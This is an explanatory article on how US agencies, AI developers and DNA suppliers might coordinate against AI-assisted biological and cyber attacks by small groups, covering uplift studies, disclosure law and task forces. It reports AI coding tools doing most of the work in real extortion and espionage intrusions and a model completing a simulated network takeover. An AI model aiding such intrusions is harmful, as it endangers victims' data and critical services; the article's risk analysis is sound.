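# Government coordination against AI-assisted catastrophic attacks by small groups

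## Why attacks by small groups need coordination

Government coordination against AI-assisted attacks means getting police forces, intelligence services, health agencies and private companies to act together when a few people try to use AI to cause harm on a very large scale. The attacks that cause the most concern are biological attacks, which release a disease or toxin, and cyberattacks on systems such as power grids and banks. Governments built most of these arrangements before modern AI, to deal with terrorism, epidemics and computer crime, and are now working out how AI companies fit in.

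A small group is an individual, a cell or a loose network that acts without the resources of a state. In *AI risks from non-state actors*, a collection of essays from the Brookings Institution, Chan warns that such groups may now reach capabilities that once belonged to armed forces and large states. This effect is usually called uplift, the increase in what a person can do with an AI system compared with other tools, such as a search engine. How much uplift current systems give is an empirical question. Most of the worry is about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and about AI developers, the companies that train and release them.

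Catastrophic harm is death, injury or disruption on a scale that overwhelms the services meant to contain it, as when a region has more patients than its hospitals can treat. There is no natural cut-off in deaths or dollars, but a ransom demand against one firm falls well below this scale. Chan's examples of attacks that would reach it are an engineered pathogen with large-scale or even global effects, and a cyberattack on a major utility or bank that destabilises a country's energy or financial system.

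### The stages of an attack

An attack of this kind passes through six stages, and different people are in a position to notice each one.

| Stage | What happens | Who may notice |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Someone decides to cause mass harm | Family, friends, online contacts, police |
| Knowledge | The group learns how to do it | AI developers, teachers, online forums |
| Materials | The group obtains what it needs | DNA suppliers, equipment sellers, hosting companies |
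| Preparation | The group makes, tests or rehearses | Neighbours, landlords, network security staff |
| Attack | The group releases the agent or launches the code | Victims, network operators |
| Spread | Harm passes from the first victims to others | Hospitals, health agencies, software makers |

The stages overlap and vary widely in length. A cyberattack may need almost no materials and can go from preparation to spread in an afternoon. A biological attack usually takes longer and leaves physical traces. AI could help at several points. Chan mentions finding materials, carrying out laboratory procedures and dispersing a pathogen, and he regards dispersal as a key bottleneck for attackers.

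Stopping an attack early takes few resources, but the early evidence is poor because signs such as anger or reading about diseases are common. Good evidence comes only after patients are in hospital.

### Why threats of retaliation work poorly

States protect themselves from other states partly by deterrence. *Deterring Terrorism* (Trager and Zagorcheva, 2006) describes deterrence as a threat combined with an offer: the state makes an adversary expect a worse outcome if it takes some action and a better one if it refrains. A state can deter by punishment, which means threatening something the adversary values, or by denial, which means making an attack look too difficult or too unlikely to succeed to be worth trying. Punishment works only if the state can reach something the adversary values more than what it expects to gain from attacking, and only if the adversary believes it will be punished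 if it attacks and spared if it doesn't. A government has cities and an army to lose, so another government can often meet these conditions.

Critics of deterrence gave three reasons why it fails against terrorists: they are irrational, they are willing to die for their cause, or they are impossible to find and so have no "return address" for retaliation. Trager and Zagorcheva set out these arguments before answering them. Matthew Bunn made the last point about al-Qaeda in testimony to Canadian legislators (reproduced on openparliament.ca). He said a government can deter a state that sponsors a group, but al-Qaeda had no comparable territory to defend. However, he did not think deterrence was irrelevant to al-Qaeda.

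Trager and Zagorcheva argue that the critics dismissed deterrence too soon. They say that terrorist groups usually rank their goals and choose means to suit them, that parts of their support networks are less committed than the attackers, and that a powerful state can threaten a group's political aims even when it cannot find the members. Their main example is the southern Philippines, where the US and Philippine governments accommodated some of the political goals of the Moro Islamic Liberation Front, an armed separatist movement, and then threatened to withdraw that accommodation if the Front cooperated with al-Qaida. *Global Counterterrorism*, a Canadian paper on the same problem, takes a similar view on the grounds that groups must recruit, train, arm and fund their followers, and a state can make each of these harder or riskier.

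This answer is good for an organisation with a programme and a payroll, but much weaker for a man working alone, who has no followers to pay and may have no demand that any government could grant. Trager and Zagorcheva claim that groups are rational, not that every individual in them is. AI may weaken their answer further. If a model supplies the expertise, a group no longer needs to recruit a hesitant specialist, who may have been the easiest member to frighten off. This is an inference, and its strength depends on how much the models actually help.

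Governments can still use denial, and they can still put pressure on the people and firms around the attacker. Nautilus Institute's *Non-State Actors, Nuclear Next Use, and Deterrence* concedes that deeply motivated terrorists are very difficult to deter, but finds that a strong legal framework can strengthen deterrence of those who help them. For example, a government can find and penalise a DNA company even if it cannot find the company's customer. Both approaches, however, depend on somebody noticing the attack during preparation. Trager and Zagorcheva allow for threats triggered by a precursor to an attack, but a government has to see the precursor to act on it. Zheng Lefeng, another contributor to the Brookings collection, observes that traditional counterterrorism watches physical materials, money and hierarchical networks, and that AI undermines this approach by letting a group scale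 up its operations without a larger organisation.

### Four fragments of one plot

An invented case shows why noticing is hard. Over ten weeks in one American city, four things happen.

An AI developer's monitoring software flags a user who has spent several evenings asking a chatbot about a dangerous disease. The chatbot refused to answer some of the questions. The user also wrote bitterly about a city that had ignored him. An employee reads the conversations and finds no target, date or plan. Students, novelists and anxious people write similar things.

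A DNA supplier receives an order from a newly registered company with no research record. Part of the sequence resembles an entry on the supplier's watch list. When the supplier asks about it, the customer promptly replies that he is developing a diagnostic test.

A woman calls the police to say that her brother has filled his garage with laboratory equipment and keeps saying that people will be sorry. An officer visits and finds that the equipment is legal and the brother is polite.

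A hospital admits five patients in a week with a severe illness its doctors cannot identify. The patients do not know one another.

Nobody in this story has been careless. The developer has an e-mail address, the supplier has a company name, the police have a street address, and the hospital has five names, none of which is the brother's. Someone would have to match these details before anyone could see that they were part of a single plot.

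A rough calculation shows how much matching the fragments would help. Suppose, again using invented figures, that one resident in a million is planning such an attack, and that each of the three fragments about the man himself is a hundred times likelier to come from a plotter than from an innocent person. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, multiplies the odds by a hundred for each fragment. They rise from one in a million to about one in 10,000 after the conversations, one in 100 after the DNA order, and roughly even after the sister's call. This overstates the gain because it treats the fragments as independent, when a bad-tempered amateur biologist with no plans for an attack might produce all three. Even so, somebody ought to check the combined evidence, although no single body would pursue the fragments it held alone.

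### What each body may pass on

The AI developer probably falls under the Stored Communications Act, the federal statute that restricts when providers may disclose what their customers write. According to *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* (2026), the law firm Perkins Coie's report of a conference panel, the panellists thought the Act likely covers many chatbots but acknowledged that its outdated definitions could lead a court to disagree. If the Act does apply, its most relevant exception is for emergencies. Under the text in the U.S. Code (2010), which Civic Source's copy from May 2026 repeats, a provider may disclose messages to a governmental entity when it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury and that disclosure cannot wait. Bitter remarks and some questions about a disease hardly meet that test. The clause permits but does not require a referral, meaning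 a developer's report to the authorities about a particular user, and it gives no ground for warning the DNA supplier. If the man had used an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, no developer would have had a conversation to report.

The DNA supplier has more freedom. In *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2023), the US Department of Health and Human Services recommends synthesis screening, which means checking orders for synthetic DNA or RNA, and the customers who place them, for signs of danger. If the customer's answers do not resolve a concern, the supplier should refuse the order and report it to the FBI. The guidance also urges suppliers to avoid violating personal privacy and to protect customers' identities, which discourages them from sharing a customer's name with other suppliers on suspicion alone. The guidance is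 voluntary, and Gammack, who works at a DNA company, writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that firms that skip the checks may win the order.

A stricter policy arrived on 5 November 2026. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, explains that recipients of federal life-sciences money will have to buy from certified suppliers, which must report flagged orders. The policy takes full effect in October 2027. It does not cover a man spending his own money, and in this case his answer about the diagnostic test may have satisfied the supplier anyway.

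Police may generally pass a tip to other forces and to the FBI. Entering it in a shared database is harder, because federal regulations allow federally funded intelligence systems that cross jurisdictions to keep information on a person only if there is reasonable suspicion of criminal conduct. A legal laboratory and an angry remark may not meet that standard. The officer also cannot count on getting the chatbot conversations by asking for them. Perkins Coie's panellists argued that the Fourth Amendment, the constitutional limit on searches, generally requires police to get a warrant for them, though the question remains open.

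The federal privacy rule for health records appears in the government's online regulations (eCFR) under *Uses and disclosures for which an authorization or opportunity to agree*. It lets a hospital report disease to a public health authority without the patient's consent, so the five cases can go to the health department at once. The hospital can disclose information to the police only with a court order or on another listed ground, such as a suspicion that a death resulted from crime. When police want only to identify or locate a suspect, it may not hand over analyses of body fluids or tissue. Two wider exceptions let it tell anyone reasonably able to prevent a serious and imminent threat, and give information to authorised federal officials for lawful intelligence work.

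Under these rules, the developer may disclose information when it believes there is an emergency, and the hospital may disclose it beyond the health department when it believes a threat is imminent, but each is unlikely to believe this until it has heard from the others. The supplier can report to the FBI, and the hospital to the health department, under lower thresholds, but those reports go to different offices. The health rule offers one way around this problem, because it presumes that a hospital acted in good faith if it relied on a credible statement from someone with apparent knowledge or authority. An office that already had the other parties' information could make that statement.

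### Prevention, information sharing and response

Prevention means stopping an attack before it happens, for example by refusing a DNA order, arresting a plotter or repairing a software flaw. Response starts once an attack has begun, and includes finding the cause, treating the sick, restoring systems and tracing the attacker. Information sharing helps with both, and means passing information about threats, vulnerabilities or incidents between organisations under agreed rules. The hospital's report comes too late to prevent the first infections, but it could still limit the spread. Combined with the sister's call, it could also lead police to the garage before a second release.

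How well information sharing works depends heavily on the kind of attack. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026), an essay on AI and national security, describes cyberattacks as common and fairly predictable, with relatively developed structures for sharing unclassified information about them. One bank can send another a sample of malicious code without naming a customer, and the second bank can block it the same day. Firms in many sectors do this through an Information Sharing and Analysis Center (ISAC). Researchers who find a software flaw often tell the maker privately so that it can repair the flaw before the public learns of it, a practice known as coordinated vulnerability disclosure. Because cyberattacks are so frequent, everyone involved soon learns which warnings were useful.

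Biological attacks have been too rare to give defenders such practice. Among the best known are those by the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo and the anthrax letters of 2001. Hersman points out that much of the relevant threat information is also highly sensitive. A description precise enough to help a developer recognise an attacker might also help an attacker, so warnings have to go to a small number of vetted people. Hersman writes that government and industry have no pre-established mechanism for sharing information about biological risks. This is an overstatement for DNA suppliers, which have been told they can contact the FBI, but it is more accurate for AI developers. She argues that the bodies now connecting developers with government lack the necessary legal authority, classified computer systems and cleared staff.

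Some members of Congress want to bring biotechnology closer to the cyber model. Bills announced on 24 September 2026 would give the industry representation on the councils through which other critical sectors deal with government, and would direct CISA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, to help protect genetic data (National Law Review, *Bipartisan, Bicameral Bills Would Designate Biotechnology and Biomanufacturing as Critical Infrastructure*, 2026). These measures would protect laboratories and their data from intruders, but they would not give the supplier in the invented case a new place to report its odd order.

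### Four questions for any arrangement

An arrangement that suits banks or hospitals may not suit AI developers. Four questions help to tell.

1. What exactly does the sharer pass on? A sample of malicious code contains little about any customer. A chatbot conversation may contain a person's illnesses, politics and private fears, so a scheme built for the code cannot simply take in the conversation.
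2. Who runs the hub, the office where the information arrives? It may be a fusion centre, where staff of several agencies combine what each holds, or a clearinghouse, which receives reports, removes duplicates, checks them and passes them on. Companies may also run a hub themselves. A police hub can investigate, but firms may tell it less than they would tell one another.
3. What legal protection does the sharer have? A safe harbour is a legal rule that protects those who share information from liability for having shared it. Without one, a developer that reports an innocent user risks a lawsuit, and its lawyers will advise it to wait for something worse.
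4. Who must act on receipt? If the developer's referral reaches an office that has no duty to open it, or no power to ask the DNA supplier a question, the brother's conversations have moved from one file to another.

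## What AI has added to small groups' capabilities

How much governments should do to stop attacks by small groups depends partly on how much AI has added to their capabilities. AI's contribution so far differs between biology and computing. Leading models outscore most experts on written biology tests, but in the largest laboratory trial they gave beginners no clear advantage. In computing, criminals have already used AI to break into real organisations.

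### Tests of biological knowledge

The best-known measure is the Virology Capabilities Test, made by SecureBio, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Its 322 questions are about finding and fixing the fault in a failed experiment. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, three dozen leading experts averaged 22% on portions of the test, while the latest models, working without a human, scored between 55% and 61%. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, reports that OpenAI's o3, a model from 2025, beat 94% of virologists on questions from their own specialties.

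A capable model may still be of little use to someone who doesn't know what to ask. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices on eight groups of biology tasks that need only a computer. Novices given long sessions with several large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots, were 4.16 times as accurate as those who had only the internet, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field. On the virology test, the novices with models scored 28%, above the experts' average but far below what the latest models score alone. They probably didn't draw out, or didn't trust, much of what their models could have told them.

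*ABC-Bench* (2026) goes beyond questions and answers to measure how well models carry out multi-step tasks that combine biology with software. The leading models match or exceed human experts. In one demonstration, an OpenAI model wrote and ran the instructions for a laboratory robot, which successfully joined pieces of DNA. Such robots could replace some of the manual skill that beginners lack, though a plotter would need access to one.

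*Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research institute RAND, found that many older test tasks are now too easy to yield useful information about models. Recent gains are concentrated in the difficult tasks, which researchers expect to matter most for real-world risk. That expectation is still a theory, and only studies of people can test it.

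### Planning exercises and developers' thresholds

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes two of the first such studies, which asked people to plan an attack on paper. OpenAI tested 100 participants and found that those with GPT-4 and the internet gave slightly more accurate answers than those with the internet alone, but the difference could have been due to chance. A RAND exercise found no significant difference between plans written with and without a language model. Both studies used models that developers have long since replaced.

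The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November, describes a newer study by the AI developer Reflection. Novices planned the reconstruction of a dangerous virus using either an early version of Reflection's Beam model or another model, Kimi K3, and did no laboratory work. Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material help, but acknowledged that the sample was small and contained a significant outlier, and that the result was not statistically significant. The study therefore cannot show that the models give no help. Because it compared them only with each other, it also cannot show how much either adds beyond a search engine. Reflection says it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

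People with training may gain more from AI than novices do. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the safety report published with the model, describes planning exercises for biologists with doctorates. Those who had a model scored 0.64 on a scale from zero to one, against 0.37 for those with only the internet. The assessors considered none of the plans fully workable. The result matters because a small group might include a disaffected scientist, and most published trials have tested beginners.

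Developers use results like these to decide which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google tightened their precautions in 2025 because, as Hindustan Times reports, they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background develop biological weapons. OpenAI calls this level of capability "High" and defines it as meaningful help for a novice in creating a known biological or chemical threat. It treats GPT-5.5 as High in the model's 2026 system card. Anthropic separates help with known weapons from help with new ones that could do more damage than any past catastrophe, and it judged that Mythos Preview had not reached the threshold for new weapons.

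These decisions are precautionary. Failing to rule out a danger does not show that it exists, so a "High" rating is weak evidence of how much a real attacker would gain. Developers also write the thresholds, run most of the tests and judge the results.

### The 2025 laboratory trial

The strongest evidence on beginners comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, February 2026). The researchers ran the trial for Active Site, another non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. They randomly gave 77 of them access to both the internet and language models, and the other 76 access to only the internet.

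Participants worked alone in an equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They received safety training and a short course on using language models, but no biology teaching. Together, their tasks modelled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles. Staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each came from.

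The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The developers had switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests, so this filtering cannot explain the results.

| Outcome | Language models and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Grew cells successfully, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Grew cells successfully, those who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

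On the main measure, the internet group was ahead by one person. The language-model group's advantage in growing cells was statistically significant only among people who attended regularly, and it deserves some caution because the researchers made several such comparisons. The language-model group reached that goal about six days sooner. It also had more people at 21 of the 22 stages of the work, though few people in either group finished.

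Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues later combined the results from all the tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that language models multiply a novice's chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with anything from a reduction of about a quarter to more than a doubling, including no effect. The researchers chose this analysis after the trial, so the result is suggestive rather than a test of a prediction made beforehand.

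The trial was also less sensitive than its size suggests. Its designers had assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the language-model group would complete the core tasks. At the completion rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The headline result is therefore good evidence against a dramatic effect from mid-2025 models, but poor evidence against a moderate one.

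The conditions favoured the participants in some ways, since they did not have to find a laboratory, buy materials or avoid attention. The researchers had also simplified some of the tasks and did not ask anyone to combine them into one continuous project. But the trial may still understate the risk, because participants could not study outside the sessions and many used the models clumsily. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their figures as a worst case for frontier models.

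### Why the beginners failed

Better models could quickly change the outcome if the beginners failed because the models gave them bad advice, but may not help much if the beginners failed because they lacked hands-on skill.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans examined the participants' chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a joint SecureBio and RAND analysis published in November 2026. They concentrated on a part of the DNA task that needs only a computer, in which participants chose which of the supplied pieces to join and how.

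Of the 77 people with language models, 60 requested materials for this task, and the original analysis counted 56 of those as having chosen correctly. However, many had requested both right and wrong pieces, then used the wrong ones at the bench. The notebooks showed that only 29 people used both the right pieces and a suitable method. Twelve of the 77 completed the assembly, which is 21% of the 56 counted as choosing correctly and 41% of the 29 who used the right pieces and a suitable method.

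The difference matters because it means much of the failure happened at the computer rather than at the lab bench. Joe Torres, a senior author of the trial, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". But the 41% is an upper estimate, because people who chose the right pieces may have been more careful in general, and the others might have failed at the bench even with perfect advice. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because some techniques are easier to copy from a video than from text.

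Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and answer badly worded questions better. The researchers expect a new trial to show a larger effect. The prediction is reasonable, but the published laboratory evidence still comes from mid-2025 models.

### Skill, materials and intent

Sceptics argue that chatbots make information easier to get, but that information was never the main obstacle. Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, points out that instructions for most of the relevant techniques have been public for decades. Beginners lack tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn through repetition and from a teacher and can rarely write down. She describes students who needed more than fifty attempts to learn to move small amounts of liquid properly.

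Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that the term "tacit knowledge" lumps together skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but needs years to learn to diagnose an unfamiliar failure. They accept that this kind of judgment is a real barrier, but claim that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only the basic skills.

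The Active Site trial partly supports both sides of the dispute. More than half of the internet-only group learned to grow cells without a teacher, which the researchers had not expected because the task depends so much on unwritten skill. Yet only about one person in seventeen, across both groups, completed the whole core sequence. The two sides therefore disagree about how much expert judgment a dangerous project requires. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, told Hindustan Times that making a virus takes more than putting genetic material into cells and hoping. AI models now do well on the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures the kind of troubleshooting he has in mind, but nobody has yet shown that a beginner in the lab can make good use of their answers.

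Materials are a separate obstacle that AI does less to remove. A chatbot can suggest what to buy but cannot supply it. Hindustan Times notes that some laboratory kits cost only a few hundred dollars online, so equipment alone is an unreliable barrier. Governments have more influence over access to synthetic DNA, since a plotter has to get it from a supplier.

Intent may be the most important barrier. David Manheim, who founded a research organisation on long-term risks, told Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that the first question about terrorism is why there is so little of it. Few people want to commit mass murder, and those who do rarely have advanced biological training. But Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argues that if the world has been safe because malice and expertise seldom occur in the same person, a tool that supplies the expertise removes that protection.

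Forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* judged that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a repeat of the Active Site trial found a fivefold improvement. They evidently thought that skill was only one of the obstacles. A fivefold improvement is well above 2.62, the top of the trial's interval. These forecasts are opinions about an event with almost no track record, and the same forecasters had overestimated how many participants would complete the core tasks.

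There is no known case of AI enabling a biological attack, although some people who planned other kinds of violence have consulted chatbots. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1*, from October 2026, adds that there is no public evidence of an AI system starting a biological weapons project by itself.

### Cyberattacks

The sceptics' argument is weaker for cyberattacks, because an AI system can carry out much of the work itself. Testers measure this by letting a model attack a cyber range, which is a simulated computer network. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the government body that tests AI models, built one that imitates a company's network and requires 32 steps to take over. OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024, completed fewer than two steps on average. In April 2026 UK AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all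 32, which it did in three of ten attempts.

The simulated network had no staff defending it, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms, so the result is a better guide to the danger for a poorly protected firm than for a well-run bank. Anthropic did not make Mythos Preview generally available, but gave selected companies access through Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing software flaws.

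The clearest real case of a small group using AI is a data extortion scheme that Anthropic disclosed in August 2025. A criminal used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services. He or she then threatened to publish it, sometimes demanding more than $500,000. The model helped with the break-ins, sorted the stolen files and drafted the threats, work that would once have taken several people.

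An espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 was larger, but Anthropic attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers used Claude Code to target about thirty organisations and broke into a few. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, though the passwords it reported were sometimes invalid. The campaign shows how far attackers can automate an intrusion, but it is less informative about small groups because a state can supply skilled operators to choose the targets and correct the model's mistakes.

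Both accounts come from Anthropic, whose product the attackers used, and outsiders can check little of what it reported. The accounts also leave out any attackers Anthropic failed to catch. The evidence shows that AI makes serious cybercrime easier for small groups, but not yet that it lets them cause a catastrophe, since neither attack came close to overwhelming a country's services.

### Acting before proof

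Sceptics can fairly ask why governments should prepare for a biological threat that the best trial failed to find. *Five Things (June 5, 2026)* (2026), a science newsletter, answers that a missed danger in biology does far more harm than a false alarm, and that critics rarely consider the harm that waiting could do. Taken alone, this argument would justify almost any restriction, and safeguards do harm too when they obstruct a vaccine researcher or send police to an innocent hobbyist. The argument is strongest for measures that impose little burden and are easy to reverse.

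A stronger reason to act early is that trial results lag behind model releases. The Active Site trial ended in August 2025, its results appeared six months later, and an explanation of the models' errors followed in November 2026. By then developers had released much more capable models. A government that waits for a laboratory trial will always get results for an earlier generation of models, and if those models are open-weight, nobody can withdraw them once the results arrive.

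The trial also suggests that there may be time to notice a beginner who is planning an attack. Participants with language models sent an average of 23 prompts a day, or more than 800 each over the eight weeks, and most of them still failed. A plotter who needed that much help from a commercial chatbot would leave a long record with its developer.

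## Which agencies are responsible and who coordinates them

In the United States, the responsible agency depends on whether the plot involves a pathogen or a computer, and on whether the attack has begun. Congress and successive presidents assigned these duties one at a time, mostly to address other dangers.

| Body | Duty in cyber | Duty in biology |
|---|---|---|
| FBI (Justice Department) | Investigates intrusions and pursues attackers | Investigates suspected bioterrorism; takes reports from DNA suppliers |
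| Intelligence agencies | Watch foreign attackers and support the response to an incident | Assess which foreign states and groups want biological weapons |
| Homeland Security, including CISA | Warns firms and helps victims recover | Samples city air for pathogens; analyses evidence for the FBI |
| Health | Helps hospitals protect their systems | Leads the medical response; regulates laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens |
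| Energy | Helps power, oil and gas companies protect their systems | Lends the scientists and computers of its national laboratories |
| Commerce | Writes security standards; tests AI models through CAISI | Controls exports of some pathogens and equipment; tests AI models through CAISI |
| Defense | Runs military operations against foreign attackers | Protects troops; supports civilian agencies on request |
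| White House | Coordinates policy through the National Cyber Director | Coordinates policy through the National Security Council's staff |

The Agriculture Department is responsible for diseases of crops and livestock, and state and local health departments do much of the work of detecting outbreaks.

The division of labour is clearest for cyberattacks. Presidential Policy Directive 41, which President Obama issued in 2016, split the federal response to a serious incident into three jobs. The FBI pursues the attacker, Homeland Security helps the victim repair its systems, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence brings together what the intelligence agencies know. CISA, which Congress created in 2018, does Homeland Security's part.

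Even so, coordination depends on one agency contacting another. In May 2021 a ransomware attack, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment, led Colonial Pipeline to shut down a major fuel line to the US east coast. The company did not contact CISA. Brandon Wales, then CISA's acting head, told a Senate committee that the FBI had brought the agency in.

The handover is harder in a biological attack because nobody knows at first whether an outbreak is a crime. Under a 2003 directive from President George W. Bush, the Attorney General leads the criminal investigation of a terrorist attack and the Secretary of Homeland Security manages the overall federal response. The Health Department leads the medical response. In the invented plot described earlier, health officials would handle the five hospital patients until somebody connected them with the brother's garage, and then all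 three departments would have lead roles.

In 2011 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted more than two dozen presidential appointees with some responsibility for biodefence and found that nobody had authority over all of it. In 2015 the Blue Ribbon Study Panel on Biodefense, a group of former officials, reached a similar conclusion and recommended putting the vice president in charge.

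Some of the division between agencies is worth keeping, however. Patients may avoid a clinic that they think reports to the police, and an agency that regulates laboratories needs different staff from one that arrests people. The practical problem is getting separate agencies to act on the same evidence, and American governments have tried three ways of doing it.

### A lead agency

The simplest way to coordinate agencies is to put an existing one in charge. It already has staff, a budget and legal powers, and it will probably outlast the next election. But it cannot give orders to other departments, whose heads answer to the president and have their own budgets to defend.

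The first Trump administration's 2018 National Biodefense Strategy made the Secretary of Health and Human Services the chair of a steering committee of departments. The Government Accountability Office reported in February 2020 that the committee had no clear process for making joint decisions, and that agencies had not settled how they would combine their resources or who would enforce their agreements. Covid-19 arrived before these problems were fixed. The audit covered only the strategy's early implementation, so it is better evidence of the weak design than of its effects.

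A lead agency also needs to keep its staff. CISA shrank from about 3,400 employees at the start of 2025 to about 2,400 at the end, after the second Trump administration cut programmes and encouraged staff to leave. It had no Senate-confirmed director for almost all of that year. Supporters of the cuts said that CISA had strayed from protecting networks into policing what people said online about elections. Headcount is a crude measure of how well an agency works, and some of the lost posts had little to do with power stations or banks. But CISA kept its duty to help victims after an attack, and it needs staff to take their calls and visit damaged plants.

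### The Homeland Security weapons office

Homeland Security made a smaller attempt at a lead office in December 2017, when it merged its nuclear detection office with most of its health office to form the Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office. Congress wrote the office into law a year later. The office's programs included BioWatch, a network of air samplers in more than thirty urban areas. GAO had found in 2015 that the department lacked reliable information on whether BioWatch could detect an attack.

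In April 2024, this office completed one of the government's main early assessments of AI and weapons of mass destruction, which President Biden had requested in his October 2023 executive order on AI. Its staff warned that AI could lower the barriers for attackers at every level of skill, and that gaps in existing rules on biological and chemical safety would make the problem worse. They recommended that government, AI developers and scientists agree on guidelines and stay in closer contact. But the office had no authority over AI developers, and the Health Department, not Homeland Security, oversees much of the relevant research, so the office depended on others to adopt its recommendations.

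The office was in a weak position to press them. Its legal authority was due to expire in December 2023, and Congress extended it only for short periods. President Trump revoked Biden's order on the day he returned to office in January 2025, and his 2026 budget request proposed closing the office and spreading its work across the rest of Homeland Security. One argument for this is that the people who run border checks or protect infrastructure can make better use of a detector than a small policy office can. But few officials understand both pathogens and AI, and dispersing them leaves no obvious place to send questions that involve both.

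### A White House coordinator

Only the president can overrule a department, so a second approach puts the coordinator close to him. Congress created the National Cyber Director in January 2021. The director, whom the Senate must confirm, leads national cyber strategy and reviews whether departments' budgets fit it. The director cannot rewrite those budgets, command an operation or tell the FBI whom to investigate. The director can take a dispute to the president, but that works only if the president is willing to settle it.

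A coordinating post in the White House can be fragile, because Congress can create the office by law but has little means of making a president use it. For example, President Biden's 2022 biodefence strategy moved coordination from the Department of Health and Human Services to the White House, and Congress set up an Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy there at the end of that year. By mid-2025, news organisations were reporting that the office had lost nearly all its staff.

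### The Super Intelligence Force

The third approach, a temporary task force, is the quickest to set up. A president can announce one over a weekend, name its members and set a deadline without asking Congress. President Trump announced one on Sunday 4 October 2026, days after leading AI companies signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House. He called it the Super Intelligence Force, after his preferred term for AI. Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) reproduces his post announcing the Force, in which he gave it the task of coordinating the federal government's work on AI and keeping the United States in the lead.

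Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the Super Intelligence Force. Its three vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection and competition agency; Emil Michael, the Defense Department's head of research and engineering; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* adds that the vice president and the defense secretary are members. It also reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, take part from outside government. Notizie.it's *Super Intelligence Force*, in Italian, also lists representatives of the Health Department and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications.

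Clayton's own job gives him one advantage, which is access to what all the intelligence agencies know, including biological warnings that few people are cleared to read. He is less able to deal with an American plotting alone, because those agencies mainly look abroad and he cannot open a criminal investigation. None of the four leaders runs the FBI, CISA or the Health Department, which would do most of the work in an attack by a small group.

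The Force's remit covers much more than such attacks. According to Hindustan Times, it will look at AI risks to finance, energy, transport, agriculture, emergency services and the water supply, as well as at biosecurity. It will also consider civil liberties and the possible harm from too much regulation.

The Force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted its charter. Gold (2026) reports in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that this started a 120-day period, which ends around 12 February 2027. The members also commissioned a report on AI risk from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology, a panel of outside experts. It will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and research that could be used for good or harm, and what the White House calls "model control and accountability". According to CNA's *US's AI task force sets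 path for study and reviews*, Clayton told CNBC that Sacks will lead the study.

Clayton also described three committees. Michael leads one on reporting and response, which is designing a system for AI developers to warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of getting around a model's safeguards). Kupor leads one on critical infrastructure, and Ferguson leads one on law enforcement and responsibility. According to the White House account in NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*, Ferguson's committee is planned and would bring together the Justice Department, the FTC and other agencies to coordinate law enforcement and consumer protection.

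None of the three committees is dedicated to biosecurity. The study the Force commissioned includes the topic, so a report may discuss biological plots before any official is responsible for following up on them.

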